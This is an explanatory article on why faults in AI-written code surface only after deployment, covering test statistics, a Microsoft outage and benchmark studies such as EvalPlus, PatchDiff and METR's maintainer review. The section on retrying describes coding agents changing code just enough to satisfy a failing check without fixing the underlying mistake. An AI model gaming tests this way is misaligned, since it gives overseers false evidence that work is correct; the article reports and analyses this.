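# Hidden bugs and misleading edits in AI-generated code: why they are found only after deployment

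## How AI-written code reaches users, and what a hidden defect is

AI-generated code is code that a large language model writes, either from a request in ordinary language or by continuing code that a programmer has begun. Much of it now comes from coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files, run commands and tests, and submit changes with varying degrees of human supervision. Like code that people write, it contains defects, or bugs, that make a program behave wrongly under some condition. Tests and careful reviewers catch many of them early. Others pass every check before release and appear only when users trigger them. A defect of this kind is hidden until someone notices its effects.

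Software has always had hidden defects, but AI tools have changed how much new code is produced and who, if anyone, reads it before it is deployed.

### One change, from request to monitoring

Suppose a company runs a help desk, and each customer's administrator can publish a summary page with the latest messages from a support conversation. An engineer asks a coding agent to let administrators choose how many messages the page shows. The request includes only the part of the engineer's intention that they thought to write down, and it doesn't specify what should happen when an administrator chooses zero.

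The agent edits several files. One of them contains this Python function:

```python
def recent(messages, n):
    return messages[-n:]
```

In Python a negative position counts back from the end of a list, so `messages[-3:]` means the last three messages. But minus zero is zero, and `messages[0:]` means every message, so an administrator who enters 0 to hide the conversation will publish all of it.

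Automated tests, small programs that run the new code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, come next. The agent writes tests for one, three and five messages, and the function passes them all. These tests show only how the code behaves on the chosen inputs. When one agent writes both the function and its tests, it can easily overlook the same case in both.

The agent then opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes with a written description, and a reviewer compares the old code with the new. The reviewer may be a person, another AI system, or both in turn. A good reviewer can catch things that no test covers, such as a misread request, a security hole or the forgotten zero. But the reviewer sees only the changed lines, the surrounding code and the description, and `messages[-n:]` may not stand out because it is a common way to write this operation. Anthropic's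 *When AI builds itself* gives a rough measure of how much an extra reviewer can help. Looking back at bugs that had led to incidents on its claude.ai service, the company, which develops the Claude models, estimated that an automated Claude review of every change would have stopped about one in three before release.

If the reviewer approves, the team merges the change into the project's main code. Tests usually run again at this point, now with other people's recent work included, which can reveal conflicts between changes. The team learns nothing new about the zero from merging, and merging does not by itself release the code to users.

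Many teams first try a release in a staging environment, a copy of the live system. Help Net Security's *AI coding boom exposes cracks in cloud development* (2026) reported a survey by LocalStack in which 97% of respondents had production failures that staging could not reliably catch. The causes included network faults, different resource limits, configuration drift and failed access policies. LocalStack sells test environments for cloud software, so it has an interest in the finding, but each of these causes does depend on some property of the live system that a copy may lack. The help-desk function, by contrast, would fail just as readily in staging, but no administrator there has a reason to enter 0.

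Deployment puts the code into use with real users and data. Engineers sometimes release it to a small share of users first, which is called a canary release. Customers now supply the inputs, which before long include a 0.

The last stage is monitoring, in which software collects crashes, error messages and response times from the live system and alerts engineers when the numbers leave their normal range. This can reveal a crashed server within minutes, but it misses the defect in the summary page because the page loads quickly and the server records a success. Engineers call this a silent failure, meaning wrong behaviour that raises no error, crash or alert. The company learns of the defect when a customer finds a private conversation on a public page.

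### Fault, failure and hidden defect

The word "bug" can refer to either a fault or a failure. A fault is a mistake in the text of the program. In the help-desk example, the fault is that `recent` doesn't handle zero correctly, which has been true since the agent wrote the line. A failure is an event in which the program does the wrong thing, such as when the page shows messages that it should have withheld. The fault causes no failure as long as nobody enters 0, and when a failure does happen, it is still a failure even if nobody notices.

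A defect is hidden if it has passed the checks before release and has not yet caused a failure that anyone noticed. `recent` therefore remains a hidden defect during the days when the page is already exposing messages. It stops being one when the complaint arrives, even though the code has not changed.

A repair can introduce another hidden defect. An obvious correction, `messages[len(messages) - n:]`, handles zero properly but can return too few messages when `n` is larger than the number of messages. With three messages and a setting of five, the page shows only the last two. A test that checks only `n = 0` will still pass.

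Microsoft had the same problem on a far larger scale in November 2026, when Outlook and Teams went down for customers around the world. Drawing on Microsoft's initial report, *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) says the company had shipped a fix in July to the gateway servers in front of Microsoft 365. The fix contained a bug that made the servers lock up under a certain type of load, and it had been in production worldwide for more than three months. *Senior Engineer Cites Reported 15-Hour Microsoft Outage to Argue AI Cannot Replace* (IBTimes UK, 2026) instead attributes the outage to a problem in an earlier network capacity upgrade that a later network change exposed. In both accounts, an existing fault caused the outage only when conditions changed. Microsoft said that AI agents were not involved, so the case is evidence about hidden defects in general, not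 about AI-written ones.

### Found after merge and found after deployment

The time between merge and deployment varies widely. Some companies deploy a change within an hour, while users of an open-source library may wait months for the next release, and some merged code is never deployed. An engineer who spots the zero the morning after the merge has found the defect after merge but before any user has encountered it.

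Most research data concern merging, because public code repositories record every merge, later repair and revert (a change that undoes an earlier one). They seldom show when somebody put the software into service or what happened to its users. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) collected 220,612 closed pull requests from 489 Python projects on GitHub, the main platform for sharing code. Five coding agents had produced 9,428 of these, of which the projects merged 7,293. To compare defects, the researchers searched 2,275 merged pull requests from agents and 2,275 from people for bug-inducing commits, which are changes that introduced a fault somebody later identified. This count can include faults that developers repaired before any user ran the code, and it omits defects that nobody has found.

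The labels "agent" and "human" in these data also depend on traces left by coding tools. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues identified OpenAI's Codex by the prefix of a branch name, the agent Devin by its account, and Claude Code by a line crediting Claude as co-author. Code that a programmer pastes from a model and submits under their own name is labelled "human".

Companies have records from closer to deployment but publish little of them. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* reported figures that Pichai gave in October 2026. In the four weeks after Google launched its Argon model, engineers submitted 30% more changes, and rollbacks (reversals of changes already submitted) fell by a third. Mint cautioned that the numbers do not establish how much of the improvement came from AI, or whether it will last. Four weeks is also a short time for hidden defects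 to show up, and engineers roll back a change only after they notice a fault. On Woodruff's account, any count that stopped before November would have missed the fault in the Microsoft fix.

### Completion, delegation and vibe coding

How a person works with the model determines how much of a change they have read before it reaches the pull request. With code completion, the older method, the tool proposes the next few lines as the programmer types, and the programmer reads each proposal before accepting or rejecting it. Someone who accepts `messages[-n:]` this way is at least thinking about `n` at that moment.

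With delegation, the developer hands the whole task to an agent. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues describe how an agent can turn a feature description into a series of steps: it generates code, creates and runs tests, analyses and fixes bugs, and prepares the pull request. No one has to read the code before review. The faulty expression is then one line in a large change that already comes with passing tests, and the reviewer has to reconstruct the reasoning that a programmer using completion would have followed as the code was written.

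In vibe coding, a person describes the result they want, accepts the code without reading it closely, and judges it by running it. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term in February 2025. He had throwaway weekend projects in mind, and described accepting every change unread and pasting error messages back to the model until they went away. On the help-desk page, someone working this way would set the number to three, see three messages and move on. Silent failures stay unfixed because they produce no error message to paste back.

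These practices overlap, and an organisation with a formal review step may still accept code that nobody understands. TechRadar's *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* reported on a survey by TestMu AI, a vendor of testing tools, in which 81% of software teams admitted to having merged AI-generated code that they did not fully understand. Only 41% ran automated checks on such code before merging it. The first figure shows that the practice is widespread but not how often any one team does it, since a team that had done it once would be counted.

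### The hazard analysis of 2021

Concern about code that looks right but is wrong goes back to the first widely used code models. In July 2021 OpenAI released *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced Codex, a language model that the company had trained further on public GitHub code. A version of Codex powered GitHub Copilot, a code completion tool. Codex wrote short Python functions from descriptions and solved 28.8% of 164 test problems with one attempt at each. The researchers counted a problem as solved when the code passed a set of unit tests, partly because programmers judge one another's code in much the same way.

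One of their examples shows how limited Codex was. The description asked for a function that adds 3 to `y`, subtracts 4 from both `x` and `w`, and returns the product of the four numbers. Codex computed the new values of `y` and `x` but never used them, left `w` unchanged, and returned `z` times `w`. Even this function can pass a test by chance. If `x` = 5, `y` = 2, `z` = 3 and `w` = 5, it returns 15, which is the correct answer.

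The paper's hazard analysis, a search for risk factors that could lead to harm, listed over-reliance first. Codex might suggest solutions that "superficially appear correct" but do not do what the user intended, and the authors thought novices were particularly exposed. They expected the problem to become harder as models improved because of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system that is usually right. They based these concerns on reasoning and had not measured how closely users read the output. They called for experiments on how to keep programmers vigilant.

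Chen and colleagues did test a related point. When the code in the prompt contained subtle bugs, Codex tended to write worse code than it was capable of, even when instructed to write correct code, and the gap widened with model size. They attributed this to training, because a model that learns to continue text in the most typical way will continue buggy code with more buggy code. They distinguished such cases, in which a model could have done better, from inability, as in the arithmetic example. They also speculated that a far more capable model, trained on user approval, might one day produce harmful code that looks good even on careful inspection. Their proposed remedies included clear documentation, careful interface design and mandatory code review. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes the framework behind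 the analysis, which extended to social, political and economic hazards.

The error rates of 2021 are no guide to present systems. The name Codex now refers to a software engineering agent that OpenAI launched in May 2025, according to a later update to the company's paper *Evaluating large language models trained on code* (2021). The paper's hazard analysis assumed that a programmer asks for a function and then looks at it, but delegation and vibe coding have since weakened that assumption.

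### How much code AI systems write

The largest figures come from companies that develop and sell the models. Pichai (2026), in *Cloud Next ‘26*, said that 75% of new code at Google was "AI-generated and approved by engineers" in April 2026. The share had been 25% in October 2024 and 50% by the autumn of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by*. Pichai did not explain in the announcement how Google decides that a line is AI-generated. By October he was calling the number "meaningless", saying that AI now influences all the code Google touches, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*.

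Anthropic put Claude's share of the lines it merged to production at more than 80% in May 2026, counting only lines it could attribute to Claude. Its leaders have also estimated 90% or more, a figure that includes scripts and experimental code. The company regards the lower figure as conservative because its attribution has gaps and other automatic tools produced some of the remaining lines. It also found that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that human review had become a bottleneck.

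Percentages from outside these companies are lower, and they measure different things. A study in the journal *Science*, described by Fortune (2026), found that AI had written about 29% of Python functions in the United States on GitHub. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cited a survey by the software company Sonar, in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted an average of 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. That figure includes code that AI only assisted with, and it relies on respondents' memory, which is weaker evidence than a count. Nobody has measured the share for the industry as a whole.

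According to Help Net Security, respondents to the LocalStack survey estimated that nearly 40% of AI-generated code never reaches production, although 65% of them also said their teams now generate at least twice as much code as before they adopted AI.

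## Why passing tests says little about rare failures

One test with the number 0 would have exposed the fault on the help-desk page, but somebody had to think of it. When nobody thinks of the trigger, a test can find the fault before release only by chance. That chance is small for rare triggers, while users may hit the same trigger within minutes of deployment.

### The chance of exposing a rare fault

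Suppose a defect causes a failure in a fraction p of uses. Suppose also that each test is a fresh use, picked at random in the way that real uses arise. A single test misses the defect with probability 1 − p. If the tests are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next, all n of them miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one test exposes the defect is therefore

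1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If code fails on 1 in 100,000 requests, 1,000 tests have about a 1% chance of detecting the bug (1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰). In a service that handles 10 million requests a day, the same code fails about 100 times a day. If requests arrive evenly, the first failure comes after about 14 minutes on average.

| Random tests | Chance of exposing the defect | Time in which the service receives as many requests |
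|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 9 seconds |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 86 seconds |
| 100,000 | 63% | 14 minutes |
| 300,000 | 95% | 43 minutes |

Running the same 1,000 tests every night doesn't improve the odds of finding a failure that depends only on the input, because each run repeats the same inputs. Even 100 failures a day can go unnoticed. They are 0.001% of requests, which is easy to miss among ordinary network errors, and silent failures don't appear in the error count at all.

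The calculation applies to each fault separately. If a release contains 50 unrelated faults of this kind, 1,000 random tests will expose half a fault on average, and the service will fail about 5,000 times a day. A team that ships twice as much code of the same quality but runs the same number of tests should expect about twice as many such faults to go undetected.

### How rare faults are in practice

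Evidence from IBM suggests that many faults are even rarer than one in 100,000. In *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products*, Adams (1984) estimated how long a single installation would run, on average, before each fault reported in nine large IBM products caused a problem. For about a third of the faults, the average was around 5,000 years, and for about 60% it was roughly 1,600 years or more. Only about 2% would cause a problem at a typical installation at least once every five years.

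No test team can run one machine for 5,000 years, but a product installed on 5,000 machines accumulates that much running time in a year. Somewhere, a customer therefore meets the fault. Adams could count only faults that someone had reported, so his figures probably understate the share of very rare ones.

On Adams's figures for one of the products, the most troublesome 2% of faults would account for roughly two thirds of all failures. Testing is good at finding faults that cause frequent failures, and a program improves quickly as engineers remove them. Many other faults remain, each causing very little trouble to any one user. Adams studied mainframe software written by people, and his percentages may not carry over to code from a language model. But in any widely used program, a fault that rarely affects any one user can still cause many failures across all installations.

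### What a clean run of tests can establish

A team that has run n random tests without a failure can ask how high the failure rate might still be. If the true rate is p, a clean run happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is high enough to make this probability less than 5%, a clean run would be a surprise, and the team can rule out such a rate with 95% confidence. The boundary lies where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

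Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Thus, after a thousand clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. At that rate, the service with 10 million requests a day would have 30,000 failures a day. The team needs 300,000 clean tests to support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. To support a claim of less than one failure a day, it needs 30 million, which is three full days of traffic with every answer checked.

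The rule holds only if the tests are independent and drawn from the operational profile, which is the set of inputs and conditions that the software meets in use, with their frequencies. The tests must also detect wrong answers. A check that only confirms that the summary page has loaded would pass with the setting at 0. Finally, the program must stay the same throughout. Repairing a fault creates a new program, so strictly speaking the count goes back to zero. A coding agent that alternates between testing and editing may run thousands of tests in an afternoon, but only those run after its last edit count towards the bound for the code it submits.

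In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked whether testing could ever show that software meets the strictest reliability requirements. Their main example was the standard for flight-critical systems on civil aircraft, which allows about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this standard would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on a single machine.

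Littlewood and Strigini's own argument was Bayesian: they started from a prior belief about the failure rate and updated it on the evidence. For someone who starts with almost no knowledge of the rate, a run of t hours without failure leaves roughly an even chance that the system will survive another t hours, so a year without failure gives about an even chance of a second. Claiming a billion hours without failure therefore requires either observing close to a billion hours or having very strong grounds for confidence before testing begins. They looked for such grounds in good development practice, experience with earlier products, backup programs written by separate teams, and mathematical proof, and concluded that none of these could justify a number that extreme.

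They claimed only that nobody could demonstrate this level of reliability from the evidence available, not that software this reliable cannot exist. Most commercial software doesn't need to be nearly this reliable. A help desk could tolerate one failure in a million requests, and checking a sample of three million requests would be enough to support that figure. The obstacle for ordinary software is that few teams test by sampling.

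### Why real test suites are not random samples

Programmers choose most of their tests deliberately, which can make a suite far better at finding faults than the detection formula predicts. If one administrator in 1,000 enters 0, a suite needs about 3,000 random tests for a 95% chance of exposing the fault in `recent`, while a tester who knows how Python slices lists needs only one test. Experienced testers routinely try zero, empty lists, the largest permitted value and any input that has caused trouble before.

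But deliberately chosen tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of. The agent in the help-desk example tested one, three and five messages. It could have tested every number from 1 to 1,000, and all the tests would have passed. If a bug's trigger lies outside the range the test author had in mind, the chance of detection is zero however many tests of that kind are added, so the formula overstates it.

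The rule of three doesn't apply to an ordinary test suite, because the tests aren't a random sample of real use. Half of them might exercise a feature that few customers have ever opened. A suite of 3,000 passing tests therefore doesn't show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

Coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during the tests, doesn't solve the problem either. The body of `recent` is one line long, so any single test of it gives complete coverage, but the fault remains.

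### Retrying until the tests pass

Coding agents often run the tests, read the errors, edit the code and try again before submitting. This helps when the model can solve the task, but when it can't, each new attempt gives wrong code another chance to pass.

Suppose an agent has 100 tasks and always solves 60 of them on the first attempt. Its attempts at the other 40 are always wrong, but each has a 0.2 probability of passing the tests. If the agent attempts each task once, 8 wrong changes pass on average. The team then accepts 68 changes, about 12% of which are wrong.

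The agent could instead try each task up to ten times and stop at the first attempt that passes the tests. A hard task would then produce no accepted change only if all ten wrong attempts failed, which has probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. About 36 of the 40 hard tasks (89%) would end in a wrong change that passes. The team would accept about 96 changes in all, and about 37% of them would be wrong.

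The share of tasks with passing code has risen from 68% to 96%. Every one of the additional changes is wrong, but to the team the rise looks like progress. The tests are as strict as before and still reject 80% of wrong attempts. These figures are invented, but researchers have measured how often wrong patches pass the tests of coding benchmarks.

The calculation assumes that a wrong attempt has the same chance of passing on every hard task, regardless of earlier attempts. Real attempts are likely to resemble one another. In an extreme case, every wrong attempt would pass the tests on a fifth of the hard tasks, and none would pass on the rest. Retrying would then leave the wrong share at 12%. In a milder case, wrong attempts pass with probability 0.4 on half of the hard tasks and never on the other half. The average probability is still 0.2, but ten attempts give a wrong share of about 25%.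 Any such variation between tasks brings the wrong share after ten attempts below 37%.

Feedback can instead raise the share of wrong changes. An agent that reads which check failed can change the code to satisfy that check without fixing the underlying mistake, so its later attempts may pass more often than its first. In this example the share can't exceed 40%, the proportion of tasks the model can't solve, but feedback can bring it close to that limit sooner.

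Retries can also produce correct code for some hard tasks. Suppose each attempt at a hard task is correct with probability 0.1, and wrong attempts pass with probability 0.2 as before. The share of accepted changes that are wrong then rises from about 10% with one attempt to about 25% with ten. Compared with a single attempt, more tasks end in correct code, but a passing result is weaker evidence that the code is correct.

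Rerunning a test that fails only some of the time can also hide a real fault. Programmers call such tests flaky and often blame the test. Suppose a real timing fault makes a test fail in 30% of runs. If the team's system allows three runs and accepts any pass, it catches the fault only when all three fail, which happens 2.7% of the time.

### Conditions that test environments lack

A test can use exactly the right input and still pass because the failure also needs some condition that the test machine doesn't reproduce. The LocalStack survey named several such differences between staging and live systems. Common examples include:

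- Load. A program that keeps 20 database connections open works well for one tester, and stalls when 200 users arrive together and wait for a free connection.
- Concurrency, meaning that several operations overlap in time. Two requests both read a balance of 100, each subtracts 10, and each writes back 90, so that one withdrawal disappears. Tests that run one after another never produce the overlap.
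- Real data. A live database may contain surnames with apostrophes, a customer with 40,000 orders, and records from before a now compulsory field existed.
- Dates. Some code fails on 29 February, in the hour that repeats when the clocks go back, or on the day that a security certificate expires.
- Old configurations. Customers may keep settings that the current program no longer offers, or use a phone app from two years ago that sends requests in an older format.
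- Other services. Tests often replace a payment company's system with a simple stand-in that answers at once. The real system may take the money and then respond too late, and a program that tries again will charge the customer twice.

A failure may require several conditions to occur together, a combination much rarer than any of them alone. Such a failure is also hard to foresee, because engineers may have seen each condition many times without trouble.

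### The dormant fault in Microsoft's gateways

Microsoft's outage of 12 November 2026 depended on such a combination. Microsoft's final *Post Incident Report* (2026) traced the outage to a hidden Windows defect in the gateway servers that handle traffic for Exchange Online, the company's email service. The defect was absent from standard Windows and affected only a configuration that Exchange Online used.

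The July update that contained the bug behind the Microsoft 365 outage had passed its load tests, but Microsoft ran these mainly on weaker machines with fewer processor cores. Constantin (2026) reported this from the company's preliminary findings in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*. The defect caused lock contention, in which strands of a program compete for a lock that lets only one of them use some shared data at a time. A machine with more cores can run more strands at once, so more of them can compete for the same lock. On newer servers, this competition used up the processor and memory until the machine stopped responding. The test traffic also differed from real traffic, according to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026).

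Microsoft released the update in stages over several weeks and saw no problems, because no stage produced the load that triggers the defect. On 12 November, more than three months later, maintenance had reduced the number of available servers, traffic from Teams had moved onto the Exchange Online gateways, and North American use was at its daily peak. Microsoft said this combination was within normal operating limits and would have caused no disruption without the defect. In its earlier account, the company had blamed the missing capacity, nearly 14% of the total, on an unrelated issue from the day before.

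As servers stopped responding, their traffic moved to healthy ones, which then hit the same defect. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reported that a mechanism that should have contained the failure also did not work. At the worst point, more than 80% of the gateway servers in North America were unresponsive, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026).

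The update had handled an enormous number of requests without trouble before that day, but requests that arrive in the same hour share the same load and available servers, so they are not independent tests of a defect that depends on load. Applying the rule of three to the number of requests would have put the failure rate misleadingly close to zero. It is more reasonable to count days. A hundred days without an outage rule out, with 95% confidence, only a rate above about 3% a day, or one outage every 33 days. This limit applies to future days only if the hundred days were a fair sample of them.

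Microsoft's denial that AI agents were involved, also reported in Business Today's *Microsoft sets 1 hour recovery goal after historic outage*, is supported only by the company's own word. In its first public statement, Microsoft described the cause as "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI", according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026), and El Cronista reported that the company also ruled out the use of AI tools. Microsoft also attributed the outage to an earlier network capacity upgrade in that first statement, which is why IBTimes UK gave a different explanation. In later reports, Microsoft pointed to the July update instead.

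The long delay also made the repair harder. Engineers usually deal with a bad release by returning to the previous version or switching off the new feature. Constantin reported that, according to Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive who summarised the findings in public, these methods could not quickly undo a change several months old. Engineers had to write a new update that restored the earlier behaviour. It also took them three hours to establish that the problem was the number of unavailable servers, not a surge of traffic. According to El Cronista, fixing each machine meant taking it out of service, restarting it, applying the patch, restarting it again and returning it to use. The disruption lasted from 16:20 UTC on 12 November until 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026). In Britain it affected hundreds of hospitals, general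 practices and community health services, and IBTimes Australia reported that some operations did not go ahead.

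## How coding benchmarks accept wrong code

Companies that release a coding model usually publish its scores on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with a grader, an automatic check that decides whether each task counts as solved. In most coding benchmarks the grader is a set of tests, and like any test suite it accepts some wrong code. Researchers call a change that passes the grader a plausible patch, whether or not it is correct. The tasks and many of the submitted answers are public, so outsiders can recheck the accepted answers more thoroughly.

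### HumanEval and pass@k

HumanEval is a benchmark of 164 problems on which Codex scored 28.8% in 2021. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because Codex had trained on much of GitHub, where solutions to published problems are easy to find. Each problem gives the model the first line of a Python function and a description of what it should do. The grader runs the model's code on hidden tests, 7.7 per problem on average. Comparing the code's text with a reference solution would not work, because two correct programs can look quite different. The researchers found that wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than correct ones did.

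A model's output varies from one attempt to the next, so a score has to state how many attempts the model had. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes the tests. Generating exactly k attempts per problem gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead generated n = 200 attempts per problem, counted the number c that passed, and averaged the following quantity over all problems:

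pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, so the fraction is the probability that k randomly chosen attempts all fail. If one of five attempts passes, six of the ten possible pairs contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 6/10 = 0.4.

The shortcut formula 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ, which uses the observed pass rate c/n, gives 0.36 in this example. For any k above 1, its result is too low on average. The curve flattens as the pass rate rises, so overestimating the rate by some amount raises the result less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

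Codex solved 70.2% of the problems when it had 100 attempts at each. That figure assumes that someone can identify a successful attempt, which the benchmark does with hidden tests. A version of Codex with further training solved 77.5% by the same measure, but 44.5% when the researchers chose the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability, without consulting the tests. Pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts passes, also gives wrong code k chances to pass, just as retrying does for a coding agent.

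### Wrong answers that HumanEval accepted

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, measured how much wrong code passes HumanEval's few tests. Their tool, EvalPlus, prompts ChatGPT with a problem's reference solution and some existing test inputs to generate more demanding ones. It then makes many small changes to these inputs, such as adding one to a number or repeating an item in a list, and discards any input that the problem does not allow. It runs the tested model's function and the reference solution on every remaining input and compares the outputs.

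This raised the average number of tests per problem from 9.6, by the researchers' count, to 764. Across 26 models, the largest drop in pass@k ranged from 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on k. The ranking also changed, with two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, beating ChatGPT on the extended tests but not on the original ones. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the size of the drop may not apply to current models.

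One problem asks for the elements that two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's function sorted them correctly, then converted the result to a set, a Python type that doesn't preserve order. With small numbers, the set often happens to keep the sorted order. Python places whole numbers in a small set by their remainder after division by eight, so 2, 3 and 4 come out in order, as they did in one of HumanEval's tests. EvalPlus used [6, 8, 1] as both lists. The number 8 leaves a remainder of 0 and comes out first, so the function returns 8, 1, 6.

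Liu and colleagues also reduced their enlarged suite to about 16 tests per problem, which were about as effective as the full set. They kept the tests that ran different parts of the code, exposed planted bugs or caught wrong answers from other models. A small suite can therefore be effective, but the researchers needed the large one first to know which tests to keep. They also found errors in some of HumanEval's reference solutions.

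### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Most programming work changes existing code, but HumanEval contains only standalone functions. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from changes to existing code. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. After discarding any that would not run properly, they had 2,294 tasks.

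For each task, the model receives the issue text and the project's code from before the human fix, and must produce a patch. The grader then runs two groups of tests that the model does not see. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and must pass after the patch, which is evidence that the patch resolves the issue. Tests in the second group pass on the old code and must still pass after the patch, which is evidence that the patch has not broken anything else. The patch counts as correct only if every test in both groups passes.

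The second group is usually much larger, with a median of 51 tests per task. In 60% of the tasks, the first group has only one test to check whether the patch has resolved the issue.

The best model in 2023, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. In 2024 OpenAI had software developers review 1,699 of them, with three reviewers per task, and published 500 that seemed sound as SWE-bench Verified. This set became the standard measure for coding agents, and 2026 models solve nearly all of it. In archived results from Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, Claude Opus 5 solved 97% of the tasks that would take a person between 15 minutes and an hour, and 90% of those that would take one to four hours.

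### Comparing accepted patches with the human fix

A wrong patch must behave differently from a correct one on some input. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) used this fact to look for wrong patches among 877 that SWE-bench Verified had accepted from the agents CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands.

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original developers changed when they fixed the issue, so it can accept a patch that breaks something tested in another file. When Wang and colleagues ran each project's full test suite on the accepted patches, 68 of them (7.8%) failed. Removing these patches lowered the agents' scores by an average of 4.5 percentage points.

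A tool called PatchDiff looks for faults that none of the project's tests would catch by generating new tests that distinguish two patches. It first runs the project's tests with each patch applied and records the chain of function calls that leads to the changed code. From these chains it selects up to ten functions that the existing tests call directly, because developers usually have firm expectations about how such functions behave. For each function, it gives a language model, GPT-4o mini, both patches and the surrounding code, and asks for tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. It then runs each test 20 times on each version and keeps the test only if it passes every time on one and fails at least once on the other.

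One of the issues concerned SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. When a user switched off automatic evaluation and created a point with real coordinates, SymPy raised an error about imaginary numbers. The human fix corrected the faulty check. CodeStory's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, so SymPy accepted the example in the issue but also accepted points with imaginary coordinates. PatchDiff generated a test that tried to create such a point, and only the human version rejected it.

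| Agent | Accepted patches | Failed when all the project's tests ran | Behaved differently from the human fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 311 | 26 | 91 |
| LearnByInteract | 301 | 23 | 97 |
| OpenHands | 265 | 19 | 72 |

PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 patches, or 29.6%. An issue can often be resolved in more than one acceptable way, so a difference does not prove that a patch is wrong. Wang and colleagues therefore examined a sample of 77 by hand. They judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 certainly correct, but could not decide on the other 51 because neither the issue nor the project specified which behaviour was right.

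Half of the 22 wrong patches resolved the issue but broke something else, as the SymPy patch did. Six worked for only some of the inputs the issue covered, three made unnecessary changes that caused faults, and two contained plain errors. Eight of the 22 went wrong because the agent added behaviour that the human fix did not have. Running all the project's tests would have caught only 11 of the 22.

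If the sample is representative, about 11% of all accepted patches were wrong, and the three agents' scores were about 6.4 points too high on average (the paper's abstract gives 6.2). Most of the uncertainty comes from the 51 undecided patches. If all of them were wrong, the share of wrong patches would be about 31%. Some of the patches for which PatchDiff found no difference may also be wrong, since it relied on a small, cheap model to generate the tests. The agents are from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may have a different error rate.

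### What maintainers would merge

A patch that behaves exactly like the human fix may still not be fit to merge. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of patches from SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers (the developers who decide what goes into a project) from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches written by AI agents. They worked on GitHub as they normally would, without knowing whether a person or an agent had written each patch.

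Maintainers don't always agree with one another, or with decisions their project made years ago. To allow for this, METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and the reviewers accepted only 68% of them. METR then divided each agent's acceptance rate by 68%, so an agent with 34% of its patches accepted would have an adjusted rate of 50%. The grader's pass rates were on average 24.2 percentage points higher than the adjusted acceptance rates, and 34.9 points higher than the unadjusted ones. According to METR, maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for inconsistent decisions.

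The baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 human patches. Sampling error alone could put the true acceptance rate anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and METR's error margins don't account for this. The adjusted gap also varied between projects, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest.

Reviewers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches had functional faults: they didn't resolve the issue, contained bugs or broke other code. A project that merged one of these because it passed its tests would have acquired a hidden defect. Reviewers rejected others for poor code quality, for example because they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Such code may work correctly, so the 24.2-point gap is not a measure of hidden defects.

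The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reported that many of the rejections were for functional errors, not style. The reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but reviewers also found functional errors in more of its passing patches. With Claude Opus 4, many tasks that had previously failed the tests failed only on code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

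METR warned against reading the result as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and received no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after the first review. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the quality problems. METR told the reviewers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. Reviewers also worked without the automatic checks that projects normally run on each pull request.

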